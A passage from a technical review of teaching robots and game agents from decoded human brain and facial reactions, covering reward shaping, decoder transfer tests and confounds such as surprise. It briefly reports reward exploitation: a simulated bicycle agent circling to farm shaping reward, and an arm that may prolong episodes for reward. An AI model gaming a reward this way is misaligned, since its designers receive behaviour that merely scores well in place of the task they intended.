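| Dead end | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | −0.5 |
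| Other route | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 | +0.5 |

A program that applied each reaction only to the latest action would learn to enter the dead end, while one that added up the reactions would learn to avoid it. The totals differ by exactly 1, which is the true difference in reward.

This works only if the recording includes the last reaction. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential must be zero when an episode ends. If the recording stops before the observer reacts to the result, the totals are +0.4 and −0.2, and the agent will prefer whatever looks promising.

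The potential can also change during training. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) gives the formula for this case as γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where the agent is in situation s at time t and s′ at time t′. The amount subtracted when the agent leaves a situation must match the amount added when it arrived. An observer can therefore become more optimistic between episodes, but if their expectations change during an episode, they must react to that change separately or the terms won't cancel.

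Subtracting V(s) alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a delivery robot can hand over a parcel worth 1 point and finish, or drive to a second room and hand over one worth 3 points. If it chooses each option equally often, an accurate observer expects 2 points at the start and 3 once the robot is in the second room.

| Choice | Sum of r − V(s) | Sum of r + V(s′) − V(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Small parcel | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
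| Large parcel | (0 − 2) + (3 − 3) = −2 | (0 + 3 − 2) + (3 + 0 − 3) = +1 |

With V(s) alone, the robot learns to deliver the small parcel. This leaves out the observer's pleasure when the robot enters the second room and its prospects improve. Bellebaum and Colosio found that the brain response did not move from the result to the action in people who learned by watching, so it is doubtful that observers' brain signals contain this part of the error.

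Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. In an experiment that Klassen describes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

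Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used a reward without the protective form. At each step of a similar robot-arm task, they added

α(0.5 − p)

to the task's own reward, where p is the decoded probability that the observer saw an error and α is the weight of the brain signal. The success rate was 22% without the brain signal, 37% with α at 0.3 and 14% with α at 0.5. The largest weight also produced the fewest collisions, and the researchers suggest that noise in the signal made the arm too cautious.

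As in the bicycle example, the reward design may also explain the difference in success rates. With α at 0.5, every step that seems free of error earns up to 0.25, so the arm could collect more reward by taking longer if completing the task ends the episode. But results varied so much between runs that the difference may be partly chance.

Researchers have tried to turn any kind of advice into a potential, which would solve this problem. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that learns a second value function from the advice and uses it as the potential. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method can change the best policy, and that fixing this flaw removes much of the method's benefit.

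Their alternative uses the advice only when choosing actions and gradually reduces its influence to zero. Under certain conditions, the agent then finds the best policy even if the advice is misleading. A decoder could supply the advice, but the agent would still need the task's true reward from another source.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

A related mistake can occur when a program learns from people's choices between two clips of an agent's behaviour. Most such programs assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. If an agent loses 1 point per step, two steps towards a goal and two steps away from it both total −2, but most people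 would presumably prefer the steps towards it.

If Knox and colleagues are right, these programs learn the advantage under the best policy, A\* = Q\* − V\*, and use it as if it were reward. This does no harm if the values are exact. Best actions have an A\* of 0 and all others have a negative A\*, so only a policy that always takes a best action can reach the highest possible total of 0. Using A\* as reward is the same as shaping with V\* as the potential. It makes learning easier, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best.

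Values learned from choices between clips are less safe, because the choices can't reveal a constant added to every step. If two clips are equally long, the constant doesn't change which one has the higher total. But the constant matters when the agent can end the episode. If the agent can collect a positive total by going round a loop, it will never finish, and if every loop has a negative total, it will finish as soon as it can.

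Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids, using preferences generated by a formula. They compared programs that used the learned values as reward with programs that took the action with the highest learned value. The two kinds of program performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which did better.

A reward decoder can make the same kind of error. If the designer trains it on observers who expect a reward of 0.5 per step and uses it on observers who expect 0.9, its output is 0.4 too low at every step. The decoder still ranks single events correctly, but a program scored on the sum of the outputs can gain by ending the episode early. If the new observers expect 0.2, the output is 0.3 too high, and the program can gain by prolonging the episode.

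To reduce the problem, Knox and colleagues added steps with zero reward after the end of each episode, which gave the learned values a fixed point for comparison. This brought the highest value in each situation closer to 0, though not all the way. They recommend taking the action with the highest learned value instead, since adding a constant to all the values doesn't change which action that is.

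People watching a learning agent may instead judge its actions against its current behaviour, as the virtual dog's trainers seemed to. If a designer stored their early reactions to the middling grasp as permanent rewards, the robot would still be encouraged to use that grasp after learning a better one. Reactions of this kind are therefore safer to use immediately than to save.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask observers what they expect. If reactions follow signed error, adding the stated expectation to the reaction gives the reward. For robot A, that is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. This requires knowing the expectation just before the event, on the same scale as the reward, and how much of it the reaction subtracts. Frequent questions also interrupt people, which removes much of the appeal of using involuntary reactions, and the answers may be unreliable, as Ferdinand's experiment suggested.

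If reactions track unsigned error, knowing the observer's expectation may not be enough to recover the reward. An observer who expects 0.5 and produces a reaction of 0.3 could have seen a reward of 0.2 or 0.8, so the designer also needs a sign of whether the result was good, such as a nod.

A designer could model people's expectations instead of asking about them. If people correct their expectation by a fixed fraction of each prediction error, the designer can calculate from each reaction how far the expectation will move. Suppose an observer starts with an expectation of 0.5, corrects it by half of each error and sees two successes, each worth 1. The first reaction is +0.5, so the expectation rises to 0.75. The second reaction is only +0.25, but adding 0.75 gives the correct reward of 1, whereas a decoder that still assumed an expectation of 0.5 would output 0.75. This method requires knowing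 the starting expectation and the correction fraction. A mistake in the starting value remains in every later estimate, and noise in the reactions builds up.

If an observer has the same expectation before two events in one context, the difference between the reactions equals the difference between the rewards, so the designer doesn't need to know the expectation. But the first event can change what the observer expects from the second, so experimenters should vary the order. Comparing robots A and B this way also requires an event of known reward in each context. For example, if a failure worth 0 produces a reaction of −0.9, the observer expected 0.9. With unsigned error, the designer also has to know whether the expectation is above or below the midpoint between the two rewards, because that determines whether a larger reaction means a better or worse result.

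The remaining option is to infer reward and expectation together. A single reaction isn't enough, since −0.1 could come from a reward of 0.8 when the observer expected 0.9, or a reward of 0.1 when the observer expected 0.2. More observers help if each event has the same value for all of them. If four observers with different, stable expectations see the same five events, there are 20 reactions and only nine unknowns (five rewards and four expectations). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) makes a similar point about learning rewards from other kinds of data, where combining sources or tasks can remove some of the ambiguity.

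Adding 0.1 to every reward and every expectation would leave all 20 reactions unchanged, so even if the reactions were perfect, the designer would need at least one known reward to determine this constant. In a task where the agent can choose when to stop, a wrong constant could change what the agent learns to do.

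## Tests of decoders on new tasks

A decoder would be most useful on a task whose rewards nobody has written down, so some researchers test transfer by training a decoder on a simple task and using it on another. If transfer works, the decoder must depend on something more general than the look of one game. But successful transfer doesn't show what the reactions encode unless the observers also expect something different in the new task. Researchers usually keep those expectations the same or don't measure them.

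### What a decoder can learn from its labels

Each training recording has a label, such as "+6" or "wrong", which usually comes from the task's log or from a program that computes the best action. The label therefore describes what the agent did, not what the observer thought. The decoder learns to use whatever differs between recordings with different labels. If the agent's wrong actions are also rarer than its right ones, high accuracy at telling "correct" from "wrong" doesn't show whether the decoder learned to detect errors or rare events.

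For example, suppose that the brain responds only to surprise, and that an agent errs on 20% of its actions. An observer who knows this gets 2.3 bits of surprise from each error and 0.3 from each correct action. If the noise in single recordings follows a bell curve, the decoder's AUC for telling errors from correct actions is

AUC = Φ((S<sub>wrong</sub> − S<sub>correct</sub>) / (σ√2)).

S is the surprise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. When σ is 1.6 bits, the AUC is 0.81.

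In a new game with the same error rate, the AUC is again 0.81, so the transfer looks perfect. If the agent errs half of the time and the observers know it, the AUC falls to chance level, 0.5. If it errs 80% of the time, the AUC is 0.19, so the decoder usually gives correct actions a higher error score than actual errors.

Researchers often prefer AUC to accuracy when one label is rare. A decoder that always answered "correct" would be right 80% of the time in the first game, but its AUC would be only 0.5. However, if the observer's brain responds to rare events, AUC doesn't correct for that response, because it is in the recordings themselves.

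### From the taxi to a sorting robot

Cui and colleagues tried their facial decoder on a real robot arm that sorted objects on a table. Fourteen of the 17 Robotaxi observers watched the arm, earning $2 when it put an aluminium can in the recycling bin and losing $1 when it put anything else there. The team had programmed eight movements by guiding the arm by hand, and each observer saw seven. Each movement lasted less than 20 seconds and earned or lost money at most once.

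The team still trained the decoder only on data from the taxi task, but simplified the labels to gain or loss and treated the output as a "positivity score". The original time window was too short for the new task, because people probably react to the arm picking up and placing an object, not to the joint commands sent every 25 milliseconds. The team therefore averaged the score over each whole movement, and then over all the observers who saw it.

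| Type of object in the movement | Average positivity score of each movement |
|---|---|
| A bottle (red), followed by a can | 0.163 |
| A can only | 0.156 (Waterloo), 0.138 (white), 0.087 (yellow) |
| A bottle only | 0.107 (red) |
| A box only | 0.097 (brown), 0.073 (green), 0.045 (white) |

The ranking of the eight movements by average score agreed with the money earned better than chance (Kendall's tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). The agent, the scene and the pace of events were new to the decoder, but its training data included the faces of all 14 people. Each average also combines about a dozen viewings, so the result doesn't show that a robot could judge one movement from one person's face.

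A correction could explain the highest score. If the arm started towards the bottle and then switched to the can, an observer might have expected to lose a dollar and been pleased to gain two. People who react to signed error should be happier about this than about an arm that goes straight to a can. But this movement scored only 0.007 higher than the next one, which is less than the 0.018 difference between the Waterloo can and the white can, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

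Averaging over the whole movement would also tend to hide the effect of a correction. Suppose an observer first thinks the arm is equally likely to earn $2 or lose $1, and so expects $0.50.

| Movement | Error when the arm first reaches out | Error when it switches or finishes | Total | Total ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the can | 2 − 0.5 = +1.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Towards the bottle, then to the can | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 2 − (−1) = +3 | +1.5 | 4.5 |

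As in the dead-end example, the early disappointment cancels the extra pleasure later, so the signed errors have the same total in both rows. If observers began every movement with the same expectation, perfect decoders of reward and of signed error would rank the totals of all eight movements in the same order, so the test could not favour one decoder over the other.

The transfer to the sorting task doesn't rule out surprise either. Observers may have hoped that both the taxi and the robot arm would do well, and nothing in the sorting test gave them a reason to expect failure. A decoder that had learned to treat strong reactions as signs of a loss would then have worked on both tasks.

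The timing of reactions could be more informative. To illustrate the movements, the team divided each into reaching, grasping, transferring, placing and retracting, and marked which parts led towards a good result. As in Robotaxi, people who respond to signed error should frown mostly during the approach to the wrong object, and people who respond to reward should frown when the object lands in the bin. The team's scoring method can't detect this difference because it treats all of an observer's reactions during a movement as the result of a single judgment.

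### Wrong moves in three games

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested whether error-potential decoders transfer between computer games. They object that earlier teams trained decoders on much the same task the agent was supposed to learn. That requires knowing the right actions in advance, and if they are known, the agent has little need for an observer.

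The three games were simple. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right to a target no more than three squares away. In Catch, the player moves a cart to catch a falling egg, and in Maze, the player looks for a fixed goal. Five people watched a program play, taking one action every 1.5 seconds, while electrodes recorded their EEG. Each action was labeled correct or incorrect, and the decoder had to detect errors from less than a second of EEG.

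| Training game | Test game | AUC after transfer | AUC when trained on the test game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | Maze | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Wobble | Maze | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Maze | Catch | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Maze | Wobble | 0.68 | 0.77 |

All four transfers did better than chance, and the averaged brain responses had similar shapes and timings in the three games. Part of the response to a wrong action evidently carries over to a game with different graphics and rules.

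But that part could be a response to rarity. For the Maze, Xu and colleagues wanted demonstrations that were not too far from the best solution, so wrong moves may well have been less common than right ones. They did not ask participants what they expected. If errors were about as rare in Catch, a decoder of surprise would have transferred well too. A different error rate could explain the poorer results with Wobble, but so could a weaker brain response, since Wobble was the hardest game to decode from its own recordings.

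The same games could be used to test directly whether a decoder detects errors or surprise. Researchers could train it on people watching a Maze player that errs 20% of the time, then use it on people watching one that errs 80% of the time, once they have had enough practice to know what to expect. The graphics and the correct actions would stay the same. A decoder of errors should still work, while a decoder of surprise should mislabel most errors as correct actions and most correct actions as errors.

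Another of the team's findings suggests that the signal reflects more than whether an action was right or wrong. In the Maze, the decoder detected 77% of wrong moves into a new square, compared with 72% of errors that left the agent where it was. Nine of the ten errors it detected best were moves. Xu and colleagues suggest that some errors matter more to observers than others.

Counting steps supports this. In a square grid, every move takes the agent one step closer to the goal or one step further away. An agent that stays where it is wastes one step, while one that moves away from the goal wastes two, because it has to come back.

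Differences on the screen explain the result less well. The agent blinked when it hit a wall, whereas a wrong move looked much like a correct one, so visual cues should have made collisions easier to detect. Surprise could still explain the result if people thought a step away from the goal was less likely than a collision. The difference of five percentage points is also too small to support a strong conclusion.

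The decoder's accuracy also varied about twice as much between different wrong actions as between different correct ones. The team concludes that errors come in degrees. However, if each wrong action occurred less often, the decoder's accuracy on it would be averaged over fewer examples, which alone would make it vary more.

### When errors are as common as successes

Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, showed errors about as often as successes, which largely removed the problem of errors being rare. In the first experiment, a robot arm poured orange juice into a cup or over the table. In the second, a small humanoid robot or a non-humanoid one tried to pick up a ball. People watched videos of these attempts and judged whether each action was correct, while the researchers recorded EEG from 128 places on the scalp.

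On average, the best decoders classified 62% of the pouring videos and 53% of the ball videos correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The pouring figure comes from only five people and the ball figure from 11. Three of the five saw successes on 60% of trials. This imbalance is small, and the researchers allowed for it by averaging the accuracies for the two labels, so the rarity of failures probably had little effect on the result.

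A spill is easier to see than a failed grasp, so the decoder may have detected the visual response to juice spreading over a table. Welke and colleagues accept this possibility. They note that the ball videos also looked different from each other but were much harder to decode, and that visual differences are unavoidable in everyday errors. They also suggest that a spill provokes a stronger emotional reaction.

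Repetition is a further problem. There were only ten pouring videos, and people saw each at least 72 times. The researchers divided the trials into ten parts for training and testing, so trials of the same video could appear in both. A decoder could therefore have learned to identify the response to a particular video. Keeping some videos out of the training data would have been a stricter test. After dozens of viewings, people must also have known the possible endings well, which makes it harder to say how surprising a spill still was.

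Welke and colleagues describe an experiment by Iturrate and colleagues in which a cursor, a simulated arm and a real arm moved towards a target that only the observer knew. A step to the left was correct if the target lay to the left and wrong if it lay to the right, so the decoder could not rely on what the observer saw. The decoder beat chance for 11 of the 12 people.

Neither team tested whether a decoder trained on one task worked on another. Welke's team didn't use the pouring decoder on the ball videos, and Iturrate's team trained a new decoder for each experiment. A transfer test could combine two methods from these studies to rule out common alternative explanations. It could make errors frequent, so that the decoder can't rely on their rarity, and give identical movements different labels, so that it can't rely on how the movements look.

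### Grades of failure in blood flow

Labels can also differ in how long they last. In all three tasks that people watched in Santaniello and colleagues' study, an agent that began to fail kept its bad grade until the episode ended.

This makes rarity an unlikely explanation for the whole result, because a response to surprise should fade during a long failure. But it also allows the decoder to rely on elapsed time. If an agent has a 10% chance of starting to fail in each window of the recording, 10% of agents are failing after one window and 65% after ten. A decoder that detected only how long an episode had lasted would therefore do better than chance. Blood flow changes slowly, so it might well contain information about elapsed time.

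Agents with different grades also looked different. A suboptimal robot arm moved smoothly to the wrong place, while a worst-case one jerked and sometimes dropped or threw its block. A worst-case lander crashed. The decoder could have been detecting viewers' responses to abrupt movement, which might not occur when a robot makes its mistakes smoothly.

The team also tested decoders on new people. Transfer was difficult, but retraining on a small amount of the new person's data raised the average F1 score by 17% for two grades and 41% for three. This gain doesn't show whether retraining corrected for differences in anatomy, in how people fitted the headband, or in what they expected.

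In another condition, participants controlled the agents with a keyboard or game controller. They always did so after the watching tasks, so they had already seen the agents succeed and fail. The labels still described the agent's actions, which the participant now chose. The FRN studies found that responses to signed error were stronger when people controlled the result, so a label such as "suboptimal" may correspond to a different brain response in each condition.

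### Agents that learn from the decoded signals

Some teams let an agent learn from a decoder's output. If the agent improves and nothing else in the training explains the gain, the output must usually be higher for good actions than for bad ones. This result is useful, but it is weak evidence of what the output measures.

The example of the robot with two grasps shows why. Its firm grasp succeeds 90% of the time and its clumsy grasp 30%. The average signals below are for an observer who always expects a 90% chance of success.

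| Signal | Firm grasp | Clumsy grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Signed error | 0 | −0.6 |
| Surprise, with the sign reversed | −0.47 | −2.37 |

Reward, surprise and prediction error are all higher for the firm grasp, so a program that preferred the action with the higher signal would learn to use the firm grasp from any of the three. The signals would give different results if the observer expected failure, but an experiment in which the agent simply improves doesn't test that.

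Xu and colleagues used their decoder this way in the Maze. Before the agent's training, people watched 10 or 20 demonstrations. The researchers turned the decoded errors into an extra reward, whose weight shrank as training went on. With this reward, the agent learned 2.25 times as fast. The observers watched only the demonstrations, so the agent's later progress couldn't change what they expected.

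The team also tried using a decoded reaction to every step the agent took in training, which required about 2,000 reactions per run. At one action every 1.5 seconds, watching a run would take about 50 minutes, but each person spent less than 15 minutes on a game. The team presumably reused stored recordings, in which case nobody watched the agent learn in this version either.

### A robot that improved while people watched

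The observers' expectations are more likely to have changed in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Seven people first watched a simulated robot move at random through a room with obstacles. At each step it could go forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers used a planning program to find the best action and labelled any other action an "error". They used about 600 of these actions to train a decoder for each person.

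The same people then watched for 25 minutes while the robot learned from their decoded reactions. In the last stage, the robot learned from ordinary rewards with nobody watching. At first it usually followed the behaviour it had learned from the observers, which helped it find the goal.

During calibration, errors were probably more common than correct actions. If the robot chose evenly among three actions and only one was best, two thirds of its choices were wrong. For an observer who had noticed this, the surprise would have been 0.6 bits for an error and 1.6 bits for a correct action. A decoder that relied on surprise would then have learned to classify strong responses as reactions to correct actions.

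Such a decoder should have started labeling correct actions as errors once the robot was right more than half of the time, because correct actions would then have been the less surprising ones. The robot would have unlearned what it had just learned, and its accuracy would have stayed at about 50% as long as the observers kept updating their expectations.

For five of the seven people, however, the behaviour learned from their reactions was good enough to speed up the last stage. This is weak evidence that the reactions didn't track surprise alone. The observers knew that the robot was supposed to reach a blue pillar, so turns away from it may have surprised them more than correct moves throughout, however common those errors were. Behaviour that was right half of the time might also have helped, since it only had to get the robot to the goal now and then. Akinola and colleagues don't report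 how often the robot erred in each stage, or what people expected.

The five useful decoders were 60% to 67% accurate, and the other two were 56% and 57% accurate. If two thirds of the calibration actions were errors, always answering "error" would have been about as accurate as the best decoder. But a robot can't learn to favor one action over another if every action gets the same answer, so the useful decoders must have detected some difference between the actions.

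The team also replaced the observers with a program that reported whether each action was the best one, with random errors. The robot learned well when these reports were at least 60% accurate. Random errors do little lasting harm because they average out. If each report about an action has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time with 25 reports and about 98% of the time with 101. Mistakes caused by expectations don't average out this way. If a decoder is wrong about the same 40% of actions every time, more reports only reinforce the robot's mistakes about those actions.

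### Replayed reactions

Kim and colleagues added a brain signal to a robot arm's reward, but the success rates they found are very uncertain. The average was 0.22 (spread 0.38) without the signal, 0.37 (0.45) at the signal's best weight and 0.14 (0.32) at its highest. If the spreads are standard deviations across runs, it would take about 60 runs of each kind for the 0.15 difference between the first two averages to be twice its standard error. The rates at the other weights were 0.33, 0.30 and 0.26, which doesn't suggest a smooth relation with the weight.

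An earlier system from the same laboratory gave a larger gain. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) reports a success rate of 0.39 late in training, compared with 0 for an arm rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions. An arm with a detailed, hand-designed reward reached 0.54. The highest of three weights worked best in this system, although the highest of five did worst in the later one.

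Both systems replayed old EEG recordings from 12 people, as Kim's did. The labels marked whether the robot they were watching had made an error. Each person's decoder was trained on recordings from the other 11, so these experiments tested transfer to new people. They didn't test whether a decoder could read reactions to the simulated arm, because none of the 12 had seen it.

The gains are hard to interpret because Kim, Shin and Lee describe the replayed recordings as time-aligned but don't explain how they matched a reaction to another robot with what the simulated arm had just done. If a rule selected recordings of errors whenever the arm made one, the rule had already identified the errors and the EEG only added noise. If the recordings simply came in sequence, they contained no information about the arm, and the extra reward may have helped in some other way, such as by making the arm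 explore more.

The earlier system generally performed better with more accurate decoders, which suggests that the signal contained some information about the arm's actions. The researchers compared the system with other rewards, but they did not run the simple control of playing the same recordings in random order. If the arm learned just as well from shuffled recordings, the gain could not have come from anyone's judgment of its behaviour.

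When a decoder controls a robot live, people can react to the decoder's mistakes as well as the robot's, which doesn't happen with replayed recordings. Once people know that a robot responds to them, they expect it to correct itself, so they can react again if it ignores a correct objection. Welke and colleagues describe an experiment by Salazar-Gomez and colleagues in which people watched a robot choose between two objects, and the robot changed its choice when a decoder detected an error. The decoder performed at about chance in live use, but better when the team analysed the recordings afterwards. Its performance improved when the team also took account of people's reactions to the decoder's mistakes.
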